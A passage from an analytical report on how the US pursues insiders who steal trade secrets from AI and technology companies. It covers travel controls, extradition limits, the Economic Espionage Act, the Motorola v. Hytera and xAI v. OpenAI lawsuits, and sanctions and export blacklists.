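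The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. A jury has yet to decide whether Alfozan planted the device, made the recordings without permission or meant to give them to anyone. Forlini reported in October that neither the FBI nor OpenAI had found evidence that he leaked anything.

### How states keep people from leaving

Bail conditions apply only after the state has charged someone. At Abouammo's detention hearing in Seattle, three days after his arrest, the judge proposed to send him home with a GPS monitor and without his passports. Prosecutors appealed, partly because they feared the Saudi government would get him out of the country. He stayed in custody during the appeal, and a second judge apologised to him for the delay, according to El Financiero's *Exempleado de Twitter, acusado de espiar en Arabia Saudita*. Even after a charge, courts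 disagree about how much a foreign government's possible help should count against a defendant.

Some governments control travel before anyone is under suspicion. Taiwan requires people who work on designated core technologies with government funding, including the most advanced chip-making, to get official approval before visiting China. The rule applies for three years after they leave the job, and violators can be fined up to NT$10 million. China appears to use less formal methods. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon after that some staff at the AI developer DeepSeek could not travel freely and that its parent company was holding passports. Neither report describes a published rule, and both are well over a year old.

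A system of travel approvals would have stopped Alzabarah, who had no time to apply between the evening of 2 December and the next morning. It might not have stopped Alfozan, because an official would have seen a new father taking parental leave to visit relatives and would probably have approved the trip. Approvals would also restrict the travel of everyone with sensitive work, almost all of whom have done nothing wrong, and make American companies less attractive to the foreign researchers those companies depend on.

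The United States has no such system for staff at private AI companies. An engineer with access to model weights can fly anywhere without telling the government. Airlines do send passenger lists for international flights to US border officials, so agents who already have a warrant can meet a suspect at the gate. Without a warrant, a suspect's name on the list usually gives them no grounds to act.

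American law gives investigators few ways to keep a suspect in the country without making an arrest. In England and Wales, police can arrest someone on reasonable suspicion, release them on bail before charging them, and require them to give up their passport while the investigation continues. US federal courts set bail conditions only once a case is before them. US immigration rules let officials temporarily stop a foreign national from leaving if the person is needed for an investigation, but an officer has to issue an order in each case, and the power doesn't cover American citizens.

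A short travel ban, approved by a judge on less evidence than an arrest requires, would fill part of this gap. It would also fall on some innocent people, since most alarms are false, and a ban lasting weeks could make someone miss a family funeral or lose a job. Even a good law would not have stopped Alzabarah from leaving unless the FBI had known about the confrontation in advance. Companies can give that warning by calling the police before they speak to the suspect.

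## Why suspects abroad are rarely brought back

Congress has extended American trade secret law well beyond US borders, but the government of the country where a suspect now lives decides whether they come back.

### What the Economic Espionage Act covers

A jury convicted Linwei Ding of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage, the two crimes created by the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The comparison below draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), a guide for members of Congress.

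| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone except the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent working for it |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Economic, reputational, strategic or tactical |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know it will follow | Prosecutors need not prove it |
| Longest prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
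| Largest fine for a person | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if that is more | $5 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is more |

A foreign company counts as part of a government only if that government controls or dominates it. An engineer who takes files to a private start-up in Shanghai has therefore committed ordinary theft, unless prosecutors can prove that the engineer intended the theft to benefit the Chinese state or knew it would. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum prison terms as completed crimes.

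The Justice Department argues that memorising a secret and using it elsewhere can also be theft. It still prefers cases with copied files, because a defendant who took none can claim to have come up with the same idea independently. The act also leaves people free to use the skills and general knowledge they gained in a job, which in AI research are often hard to distinguish from a secret technique.

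Section 1837 extends both crimes beyond US borders if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone committed an act in furtherance of the crime inside the United States. Most insiders at American AI companies meet the second condition when they copy the files. If an engineer copies a training recipe in San Francisco and sells it in Dubai, the law covers the sale too.

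Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer, would also meet the first condition. He has been a permanent resident since 2020, according to KSAT's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). If prosecutors added a trade-secret charge to the recording charge he denies, it could cover anything he did in Riyadh, but it would not help them arrest him there.

The act has a gap for staff outside the United States. Suppose a British citizen in an American company's London office copies a file from a server in London and sells it to a buyer in Singapore. No American took part, and nothing happened in the United States. The Congressional Research Service warns that prosecutors may be unable to charge foreign conspirators unless one of them did something in the United States. The company would have to rely on British police and law, which would be an advantage in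 this case because the police could arrest the employee.

### An extradition request, step by step

In the early 1970s the United States sent and received fewer than 50 extradition requests a year. By the mid-2000s its own requests covered almost 600 fugitives a year, according to a survey of extradition law by the Congressional Research Service. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts the average time from request to surrender at more than a year. Some cases have taken more than twelve years, and many have closed with the fugitive still at large.

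The table follows the procedure in the Justice Department's *International Extradition And Related Matters*, its rules for federal prosecutors.

| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the case | A specialist office in Washington looks at where the suspect is, their citizenship and the charges | There is no treaty, or the treaty excludes the person or the crime |
| Provisional arrest | In urgent cases, the US asks foreign police to hold the suspect while it prepares the papers | The suspect goes free if the papers miss a deadline of 30 days to three months |
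| Papers | Prosecutors send a sworn account of the facts, the relevant laws, the arrest warrant and evidence | The suspect contests small errors, which costs time |
| Delivery | The US embassy hands the request to the foreign ministry | The ministry sits on it |
| Court | A local court compares the request with the treaty and its own law | The court finds a legal bar, or appeals drag on |
| Political decision | A minister or cabinet decides whether to surrender the suspect | The government refuses for reasons of policy |
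| Surrender | US marshals collect the suspect | American courts can normally try only the crimes for which the other state gave the suspect up |

The limit in the last row, known as the rule of specialty, makes the choice of charges matter more than it does in a domestic case. If Alfozan had been in London and the extradition request had been based only on the recordings, prosecutors would have needed Britain's consent to add an economic espionage charge later.

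#### Countries without a treaty

The United States has extradition treaties with more than a hundred countries, including Britain, Canada, India, Israel, Japan and Singapore. It has none with China, Russia, Iran or Saudi Arabia. A Congressional Research Service list from about ten years ago also shows none with Taiwan, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates. The United States suspended its treaty with Hong Kong in 2020.

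Some countries extradite suspects without a treaty, but most of them want a promise that the United States would do the same for them. The United States cannot promise this in a theft case, because American law allows surrender without a treaty only for violent crimes against Americans abroad, and only if the suspect is not an American citizen or permanent resident. Prosecutors therefore rarely send requests to countries that have no extradition treaty with the United States.

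#### Refusing to surrender citizens

The Congressional Research Service calls a state's right to refuse to extradite its own citizens probably the greatest obstacle to extradition. Many US treaties allow such refusals, sometimes even for people with two nationalities. The United States has long objected to this, and a growing number of newer treaties rule out nationality as a reason to refuse.

The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and signing one would not help much with Chinese suspects. The National People's Congress' *Extradition Law of the People's Republic of China* (2000) requires the authorities to reject any request to extradite a Chinese national. Both obstacles apply to Weibao Wang, a Chinese citizen and former Apple engineer who flew to China in 2018 and whom US prosecutors charged in 2023 with stealing self-driving car technology.

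An American employee who fled to Shanghai would have less protection under Chinese law than a Chinese citizen. China could surrender that person if the conduct were a crime in both countries, carried at least a year in prison in each, and the United States promised to do the same in return. American law prevents the United States from making that promise. A higher court would examine any request, and the Supreme People's Court would review its decision. The State Council, China's cabinet, could refuse a request that the courts had approved but could not grant one that they had rejected.

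#### What counts as a crime in both countries

Almost every extradition treaty requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. American courts interpret this requirement broadly and ask only whether the particular act is criminal in both, even if the offense has a different name in each. Some other countries have been stricter and found no equivalent in their own law for conspiracy or attempt, though many modern treaties now cover these.

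Copying a company's source code to sell it is a crime in most countries with a technology industry. But if an employee recorded meetings they attended, or took a document in breach of a confidentiality agreement, another country may treat that as a civil matter.

Some extradition treaties also cover only crimes committed on the territory of the requesting state. An American who copied files while working remotely from Lisbon could be covered by section 1837 but not by such a treaty.

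#### Governments that wanted the material

Extradition relies on both governments wanting the crime punished. A government that wanted the stolen material, or helped the suspect leave, as prosecutors say Saudi Arabia helped Ali Alzabarah, would be acting against its own interests by handing the suspect over. It can refuse without admitting this. Under China's law, for example, the government can refuse any extradition that would harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interests, which could cover almost any case.

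A government's help to one of its citizens does not prove that it wanted the secrets. Prosecutors cite the Saudi-bought tickets for Alfozan's wife and son, but his lawyers say he had booked the family's original flight, for his parental leave, more than two weeks before he allegedly installed the recorder. Consulates commonly help the families of citizens in trouble, so ordinary consular help remains a possible explanation until a court hears the evidence.

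### What prosecutors do instead

Prosecutors who cannot get a suspect out of one country can wait for the suspect to visit another. The simplest way to encourage such a trip is to keep the charges secret, as prosecutors did with Alfozan until after his arrest. Secrecy can also work against someone who has already left, because a suspect who doesn't know about the charges may take a holiday in a country with an extradition treaty.

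Interpol, the international police organisation, can circulate a Red Notice asking police in its member countries to find a wanted person. The Justice Department calls it the closest thing to an international arrest warrant, but each country decides what to do with it. Police in the United States cannot arrest someone based on another country's notice alone, according to the Justice Department's *Provisional Arrests And International Extradition Requests*. Prosecutors can limit a notice to countries the suspect is likely to visit, which may keep it from a government that would warn the suspect. Issuing a notice also commits prosecutors to producing the full extradition papers by the deadline of whichever country makes the arrest.

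Investigators can also trick a suspect into travelling, which the Justice Department calls a lure. It can be as simple as a telephone invitation to a party. A senior official has to approve every lure, partly because some countries think the practice violates their sovereignty and some will not extradite anyone who was tricked into coming.

A suspect is easier to remove from a country where they are not a citizen. The United States can ask that country to deport them instead of extraditing them. If the suspect is American, the State Department can also revoke their passport, and they may then lose the right to live there. These methods can work against an American engineer who has moved to the Gulf for a job, but not against a Saudi engineer in Riyadh.

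The last lawful option is to ask the suspect's own country to prosecute. Chinese law lets the authorities refuse extradition when they are preparing their own case. The Justice Department warns that foreign prosecutions can be slow and expensive. An AI company faces a more serious problem, because the foreign prosecutors would need evidence of what the suspect took and why it was valuable. If the suspect meant to sell the secret to that country's government, providing this evidence would help the government understand it.

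US courts can try a defendant whom American agents kidnapped abroad, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1992, but the government has generally reserved kidnapping for terrorists and drug traffickers. Agents who kidnapped an engineer would risk prosecution in the other country and damage relations with a government whose help the US might need in later cases.

### Xu Yanjun: an arrest in Belgium

Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in China's Ministry of State Security, was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States to stand trial. The Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes how he invited employees of aviation companies to China, often to speak at a university. While the ministry took the visitors to dinner, his colleagues hacked or copied the computers in the visitors' hotel rooms.

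In March 2017 a GE Aviation employee in Cincinnati was invited to give a talk. The company made an engine fan module from composite materials that no competitor had managed to copy. The employee gave the talk two months later, met Xu, and accepted a payment and travel costs. After the trip, the FBI took over the correspondence and posed as the employee.

In January 2018 Xu asked for details of the design process. GE Aviation, which was helping the FBI, let the employee send a two-page document with a warning that it was proprietary. In February Xu asked for a list of the files on the employee's work computer and began discussing a meeting in Europe. On 1 April he travelled with cash and photographs of the employee to Belgium, where police arrested him.

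Belgium extradited the Chinese operative to the United States on 9 October 2018 (Reints, 2018, *A Chinese Operative Was Extradited to the U.S.*), about six months after his arrest, which was roughly half the average time or less. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him on all counts on 5 November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years on 16 November 2022.

Xu served less than seven years, counting from his arrest. In November 2024 President Joe Biden commuted his sentence to time served, on condition that he leave the United States and stay out, according to the Justice Department's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2024). The same month China freed three Americans whom Washington considered wrongfully detained, and Beijing announced that three Chinese citizens had come home, according to *China releases 3 Americans imprisoned for years* (Tucker, Madhani and Lee, 2024). The Washington Examiner's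 *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal* names Xu as one of the three. Another was Ji Chaoqun, an agent Xu had directed in Chicago, who had joined the US Army. So even after a successful extradition and conviction, a defendant may not serve the full sentence if the defendant's government holds people whom Washington wants back.

The operation is also hard to repeat with an employee who has already fled. Xu left China because he wanted something from a person the FBI controlled, and he didn't know that anyone was after him. A fugitive employee already has the files, knows that the company has noticed and can decline every invitation. In Xu's case, the FBI was involved before he had obtained anything of value, whereas most companies call it after the loss.

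The case of Xu Jiaqiang, a former software developer who is apparently no relation to the intelligence officer, based on the charges, is a closer match. He had worked in China for an American company and kept its source code after he left. He tried to sell the code to undercover officers posing as people setting up a technology business. Agents arrested him in December 2015 when he came to a hotel near New York to meet one of the officers. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced for Economic Espionage and Theft of a Trade Secret* reports that he pleaded guilty to all six counts, received five years in prison, and meant to benefit a Chinese government health agency.

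His case suggests that former employees can be caught while they are still looking for buyers and don't know that anyone suspects them. A company that discovers a theft after the thief has left should consider carefully before sending an angry letter. If the thief is in a country that will never extradite, the letter may recover nothing and end the only chance of an arrest. But the company may need to sue at once to stop a competitor from using the files, and suing would reveal its suspicions.

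### Charges without a trial

Some countries try defendants who have fled, but American federal courts normally cannot. In *Crosby v. United States* (1993), a man had disappeared before his trial for mail fraud in Minnesota, and the Supreme Court held that the federal rules of criminal procedure do not allow a trial to begin without the defendant. If the defendant flees after the trial has started, the court can continue to a verdict.

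A jury could still convict Alfozan if he fled during his trial, but the case would stop if he fled before it began, so the weeks before the trial are the most important for the prosecution.

Trying suspects in their absence would not bring them back, and some states distrust convictions of people who were not there to defend themselves. China's law, for instance, bars extradition on the basis of such a judgment unless the requesting country promises the chance of a new trial.

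A suspect indicted while abroad is therefore unlikely to be tried. Prosecutors have often brought such charges since 2014, especially against foreign hackers and intelligence officers, according to *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), a law-journal study of their purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) concluded that most such indictments had not led to arrests, but it saw other benefits, such as telling the public how an operation worked, disrupting it, and perhaps deterring individuals from working for a particular state.

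Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* discusses the charges against men in China accused of taking data on 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Its author thought the men would almost certainly never face a US court, and called the indictments by themselves a "hopelessly anemic" response.

The sceptics have the better argument about governments, which lose little when a foreign court accuses one of their officers, but an engineer has more to lose. Someone who has spent ten years in California may have friends, a house and unsold shares there. An indictment cuts them off from all of these and makes travel to more than a hundred countries dangerous. An AI researcher who can't safely visit Canada, Japan or most of Europe loses access to conferences, customers and many possible employers. These losses may not deter someone with a guaranteed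 job at home, but they should matter to a colleague who is still deciding whether to steal.

Public charges also show other companies how the theft worked, and they can support later sanctions. But a suspect who reads about the indictment will avoid the airports where police could make an arrest. It therefore makes more sense for prosecutors to keep the charges secret until the suspect has clearly stopped traveling, and then publish them.

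Charging a suspect early keeps the time limit for prosecution, normally five years for federal crimes, from expiring, but the government can't then ignore the case. A defendant who turns up years later can argue that the government violated their constitutional right to a speedy trial by making no effort to find them, so the Justice Department tells prosecutors to document every decision about whether to seek a fugitive's return.

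It is unclear how many people charged with stealing American trade secrets remain abroad. Court records undercount suspects abroad because they leave out those charged in secret and those prosecutors never charged because an arrest seemed hopeless.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea have tried for years to stop engineers from taking chip technology to China, and both have set heavier penalties for taking secrets abroad. Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act allows up to five years in prison for ordinary theft, but one to ten years if the thief intends to use the secret abroad. Since 2022, its National Security Act has punished taking designated core technologies on behalf of a foreign power with 5 to 12 years. American law has a higher maximum for economic espionage, 15 years, but no minimum. Ding's sentence, which was only for theft, was one day less than a year.

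In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former employees of the chipmaker TSMC under the newer provisions and asked for prison terms of 7 to 14 years. They alleged that the three had obtained secrets about TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment supplier. That December they also charged the supplier's Taiwanese subsidiary. Because all three suspects were in Taiwan, the case shows little about what prosecutors could have done if the suspects had been in Shanghai.

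Taiwan and China agreed in 2009 to return each other's suspects, whereas the United States has no such agreement with China. But either side may refuse to return someone if it sees a major interest of its own at stake. An engineer carrying technology that Beijing wants would be an obvious case for refusal. Cooperation has also dwindled since relations worsened in 2016.

South Korea sets a minimum prison sentence of three years for leaking "national core technology" abroad. Its police counted 27 overseas technology leaks in 2024, 20 of them to China. That total covers only cases the police solved, so it can't be used to tell how many suspects stayed out of reach. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. Like the suspects in the TSMC case, he was in the country when the police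 sought him.

The United States has had an extradition treaty with South Korea since 1999 but has none with Saudi Arabia, so an American company would have a better chance of seeing an engineer returned from Seoul than from Riyadh. However, the treaty does not oblige either country to surrender its own citizens. In 2020 a Seoul court refused to send the South Korean operator of a large child-abuse website to the United States, partly because Korean investigators still needed him. If South Korea refused to extradite an engineer because of Korean citizenship, the United States could ask it to prosecute instead. South Korea punishes technology theft severely when its own companies are the victims, but it is unclear whether it would be as strict when the victim is American and a Korean company stands to gain.

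## Lawsuits and sanctions against those who benefit

An engineer who reaches a country that won't extradite can stay there for life. The stolen technology is harder to shield from U.S. action, because it earns money only when someone, usually a company, builds a product with it. Companies need customers, banks, investors and suppliers, and some of these are in the United States or want to keep doing business there. Lawsuits, sanctions and trade restrictions all work through these ties, but they differ in whether they deter future thefts, compensate the victim, or stop anyone from using the stolen material.

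### What a civil court can order

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner of a stolen secret sue in federal court within three years of discovering the theft. The judge can grant four main remedies.

- A temporary restraining order holds things still for about two weeks until the judge can hear both sides. The order that made Xuechen Li hand over his devices for inspection was one of these.
- A seizure order sends officers to collect the stolen files without warning. The owner has to show that the holder would ignore an ordinary order, or would hide or destroy the files, and the judge must hold a hearing within seven days.
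- An injunction forbids a person or company to use or disclose the secret. It cannot keep people out of a new job merely because of what they know.
- Damages cover the owner's losses and any further profit the thief made, or set a royalty for the use. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the judge can add up to twice as much again, plus legal fees.

These tools do little against a defendant with no assets or business in the United States. An American court has authority over a foreign company only if the company has some tie to the country, such as an office or sales there. A company with no such tie can ignore the suit. Even if the court has authority and rules against the company, the owner still has to find assets to collect. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments, and Chinese courts have enforced only a few American ones. Officers also cannot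 carry out an American seizure order in China.

A company that sues must also describe the secret, usually to the other side's lawyers under a confidentiality order, which is risky when the defendant has close ties to a foreign government.

### Motorola v. Hytera

The leading case on sales abroad, *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd*, is about two-way radios. Judge David Hamilton (2024) described the facts for a federal appeals court. Hytera, a manufacturer in Shenzhen, had tried for years to match Motorola's digital radios and failed. It then hired three engineers from Motorola's business in Malaysia and gave the first of them shares that were later worth about $2.5 million. The other two took more than 10,000 technical documents, one of them while on both companies' payrolls. Hytera put parts of Motorola's source code straight into its own radios, and small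 coding errors in Motorola's software turned up in exactly the same places in Hytera's.

The engineers had downloaded the files in Malaysia, and Hytera sold the radios worldwide. The court therefore had to decide whether damages under American law could include profits from sales in other countries, and it reached opposite conclusions under two laws.

Copyright law covers foreign sales only if they follow from an infringement inside the United States. Motorola argued that the engineers had taken the code from its main server in Illinois, but it also kept copies of the database on servers in other countries and could not show which one they had used. It therefore lost its copyright claim to the foreign profits. The appeals court expected this to reduce the original $136.3 million copyright award, perhaps to a tenth of its size. AI companies also keep code on servers in several countries, so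 a company with no log of which server sent a file could lose a claim of similar size.

For trade secrets, the Seventh Circuit held that section 1837's test, an act in the United States that furthered the theft, also applies to civil suits. *Companies Should Take Notice of the Extraterritorial Reach* (Kim, DeFosse and colleagues, 2024) explains that Hytera met this test by marketing its radios at American trade fairs. A victim who can show one such act can claim damages on all sales the theft caused, in any country, according to Faegre Drinker's *Seventh Circuit Confirms Extraterritorial Reach of the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2024).

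The Transnational Litigation Blog's *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit’s Motorola Decision* (2024) objects that the court too readily carried a provision from criminal law into civil law, given the Supreme Court's worries about applying American law abroad. The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would normally sue in California, where judges need not follow it.

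| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jury's award, 2020 | $764.6 million |
| After the trial judge removed double counting | $543.7 million |
| Trade-secret part, upheld on appeal in 2024 | $407.4 million |
| Total judgment, including interest, costs and legal fees, before the copyright cut | $631.6 million |
| Paid by 4 July 2026 | $232 million |

The trade-secret part consists of $135.8 million in profits and twice that sum, $271.6 million, as punishment. It covers only sales between May 2016, when the Act took effect, and June 2019. *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera* (The Critical Communications Review, 2026) reports the payments.

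#### Collecting the money

Hytera's two American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy in 2020. That December the trial judge refused to ban Hytera's radios permanently, reasoning that a royalty would compensate Motorola. The judge later set the royalty at all of Hytera's profit on the radios. Hytera paid nothing until the court held it in contempt in August 2023, according to Motorola Solutions (2025). It had meanwhile launched a new series of radios, which it said it had designed from scratch.

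After hearing a week of evidence about the new series, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (2025) concluded that it was "in truth substantially the same product" and ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in royalties and $11.2 million in interest. Hytera appealed, and at the hearing in July 2026 the appeal judges seemed unsure that the order was right (Wood, 2026, *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign*). By August the two companies were disputing whether to add Hytera's latest product to the case (Wood, 2026, *Motorola Rival Blasts 'Rush' To Add Latest Radio To IP Fight*).

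Hytera had also filed a competing lawsuit in Shenzhen and hidden it from Motorola and the American court until November 2023, according to Courthouse News. In April 2024 the American judge banned Hytera from selling two-way radios worldwide and fined it $1 million a day until it withdrew the suit. Hytera responded faster to the sales ban than it had to years of orders to pay. It repeatedly asked the Chinese court to confirm the withdrawal, and the American appeals court lifted the penalties, according to IP Update's *Back in the USA*.

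The criminal case seems to have helped too. Hytera pleaded guilty in January 2025 to conspiring to steal trade secrets, and it paid about $157 million of the $232 million that year. It had good reason to pay before its sentencing. The judge found that the theft had cost Motorola $214 million in profits, then subtracted Hytera's civil payments, leaving no restitution to pay, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026). The sentence put Hytera on probation for five years and, as Motorola Solutions (2026) told investors, requires it to pay $100 million a year until it has cleared the civil judgment. Motorola has appealed the sentence.

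At that rate Hytera will finish paying in 2029 or 2030, more than twenty years after the engineers took the files. Motorola has also accused Hytera of selling a subsidiary for €75.5 million in breach of an order not to transfer assets (Foretek, 2025, *Motorola Urges Contempt Over Hytera's Subsidiary Sale*). Six of the seven employees whom prosecutors charged are still at large. Hytera told investors in March 2026 that its business was recovering as it expanded in Europe, Asia-Pacific and Latin America (Shao, *Hytera ordered to pay $50 million in US trade secret case*).

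Motorola had unusually strong evidence and a defendant that admitted the theft. Most victims of an insider will have less of both.

### Suing the new employer

Motorola could link Hytera directly to the engineers' downloads because Hytera had planned the theft. More often, an employee takes files and then joins a rival that may not know about them. To win a case against the rival, the victim has to show that the rival encouraged the theft, or that it obtained or used the secrets when it knew or should have known they were stolen.

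xAI tried to show this about OpenAI. It sued in September 2025, a month after suing Li, its former engineer. The first version of the case pointed to eight xAI employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again, according to Tishler (2026). Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets lawyer, summed up the ruling in a comment reproduced by Beck Reed Riden, her firm: "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one."

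xAI asked for six more months to strengthen its claims, and the court refused. The new version, filed in March, relied heavily on Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin found that xAI had not shown that he disclosed any secrets in it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Nor had xAI shown that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have, the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) adds. In her view, asking a recruit about past projects is a routine part of hiring and does not encourage theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. On 15 June she dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again.

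OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), argued that xAI was really relying on "inevitable disclosure", the theory that someone who knows one company's secrets cannot help using them in a similar job at another. California courts reject this theory because it would let employers block job changes without any proof of wrongdoing.

xAI's side of the argument has some force. The best evidence of what OpenAI received would be in OpenAI's own files, and a court normally lets a plaintiff demand those only after the case survives a motion to dismiss. A company can therefore lose because it cannot see the evidence it needs. But if a few departures were enough to open a rival's files, AI companies could put each other through years of litigation every time a research team moved. Lin's rule seems the better one, particularly since xAI could still sue Li himself.

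A company that got past this stage would then have to prove that the rival used the secret, which Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes as one of the thorniest problems in the field. Motorola could compare its software with Hytera's and find the same mistakes in both. An AI company mostly sells access to a model, and its customers see the answers but not the training code, so proof would have to come from the rival's internal code, messages and experiment records. An American judge can order a company in San Francisco to produce these, but a rival abroad may not comply. Hytera, which is based in Shenzhen, deleted stolen documents instead of handing them over.

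### Sanctions for trade-secret theft

Sanctions avoid most of these difficulties because the government can impose them without a trial. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026) presents them as a possible answer to the weakness of lawsuits and prosecutions against people overseas who gain from a theft.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act became law on 5 January 2023. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, tells the president to report to Congress at least once a year on foreigners involved in stealing American trade secrets. The theft has to be significant and has to threaten national security, foreign policy, or the country's economic health or financial stability. The president can name:

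- a person or company that knowingly took part in the theft or benefited from it
- anyone who gave the theft significant financial, material or technological support
- a company that any of these own or control, or that acts for them
- the chief executive or a director of a company named for either of the first two reasons

"Knowingly" includes cases where someone should have known. Anyone who invests in a start-up without asking where its technology came from is therefore at risk.

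The president must impose at least five of twelve penalties on a company. They include freezing its property in the United States, barring American investment in it, blocking its transfers through American banks, and putting it on a trade blacklist. The law requires the president to freeze an individual's property and bar that person from entering the country. The president can waive the penalties in the national interest, but has to explain the waiver to Congress.

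The Act has gaps that matter in insider cases. It covers only foreigners, which excludes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and anyone in the United States. An American engineer who moves to the Gulf with stolen files is therefore exempt, though the foreign company that hires the engineer is not. The Act applies only to thefts that happened on or after the day it became law. It gives no power to block imports of goods, so it cannot keep a product built on stolen designs out of American shops. It expires in January 2030 unless Congress renews it.

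#### Operation Zero

The government first used the Act on 24 February 2026, against the Russian broker Operation Zero. The State Department listed the company, its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). The Treasury listed them and several associates on the same day under a separate order (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

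Operation Zero is a broker of exploits, code that uses software flaws to break into devices. The Treasury, quoted by MeriTalk, said the broker had acquired at least eight hacking tools made only for the US government and certain allies, and had sold them to at least one unauthorised user. Peter Williams, an Australian who ran a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing the tools and selling them to a Russian broker.

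Prosecutors could reach the thief but not the buyer, a broker that was then sanctioned. The sanctions came after the sale, and freezing the broker's property neither makes its customers delete the code nor compensates L3Harris.

#### Ding's business network

On 19 October 2026 the State Department used the Act against five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding: his start-up Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets, and that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a share of the company. *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), an Associated Press report published by KSAT, includes both statements and adds that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of Ding's espionage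 convictions.

Ding made more than half of his uploads before the law existed, so the department has to base the listing on what he took later. Ding could not be a target because he was in the United States.

MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan. On 20 October it said publicly that the sanctions had come without warning and that it was in talks to have them lifted, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). If its denial is true, the government has punished a company for reading an application and publishing a write-up of the applicant. A sanctioned company has to argue its case after the penalty, whereas a trial would have tested the denial first.

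MiraclePlus also has much more to lose than Zhisuan. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, created it from the Chinese branch of the American start-up investor Y Combinator. It has backed some of China's most promising start-ups, including SiliconFlow, which runs AI models for customers, and the robot maker AgiBot. Both are considering listing their shares in Hong Kong, where banks and investors handle dollars and want to avoid trouble with the American government. Zhisuan probably has little in America to freeze, so the main effect of the sanctions listing is likely to be to warn Chinese investors that a founder who boasts of having built a former employer's systems may be a liability.

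China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised "necessary measures" without naming any. China can retaliate against American companies that do business there, and the United States has to weigh that risk each time it uses the Act.

### Export controls and trade blacklists

The US Commerce Department keeps an "Entity List" of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American goods, software or technology, and it usually refuses to grant one. In a case involving Chinese AI and quantum computing organisations but not trade secrets, CyberScoop reported that the department would review some applications under a presumption of denial and others under a policy of denial.

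Blacklisting a company can stop it from using stolen material if it needs American supplies to do so. In October 2018 the department listed Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese memory-chip maker, just before prosecutors charged it with stealing designs from the American company Micron. Jinhua's new factory relied on American machines, and its plans for mass production stalled when the machines' makers withdrew their staff. A judge acquitted Jinhua of the theft in February 2024, after the blacklisting had already done years of damage.

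AI companies also depend on suppliers, above all for advanced chips. But a listing does little to a company that already cannot buy the best American chips, or that can rent computers through someone else. Size also helps a company withstand a listing. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and is still one of China's largest technology companies. In November 2026, a US jury convicted it of conspiring to steal trade secrets, though not of racketeering, the most serious charge, according to Evertiq's *Huawei convicted of stealing trade secret* (2026).

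### Which tool does what

| Tool | Does it deter? | Does it compensate? | Does it stop use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency or seizure order | A little | No | Yes, if the files and the person are within reach and no other copy exists |
| Damages and royalties | Companies with sales or property in the United States | Yes, but slowly | No, because a royalty lets use continue at a price |
| Ban on sales | Strongly, for companies that sell worldwide | No | Only while the company fears the court |
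| Sanctions listing | Investors and brokers more than thieves | No | No, though it makes selling and raising money harder |
| Trade blacklist | Companies that rely on American supplies | No | Sometimes |

Lawsuits are the only one of the five measures that pays the victim, and only orders issued quickly can stop a secret before it spreads. Estimates of how well the five deter theft are mostly guesswork, because nobody can count the companies that turned down a stolen file. Deterrence is probably strongest among firms that hope to sell, borrow or list shares abroad. A laboratory that works only for its own government has little to fear from any of these measures.

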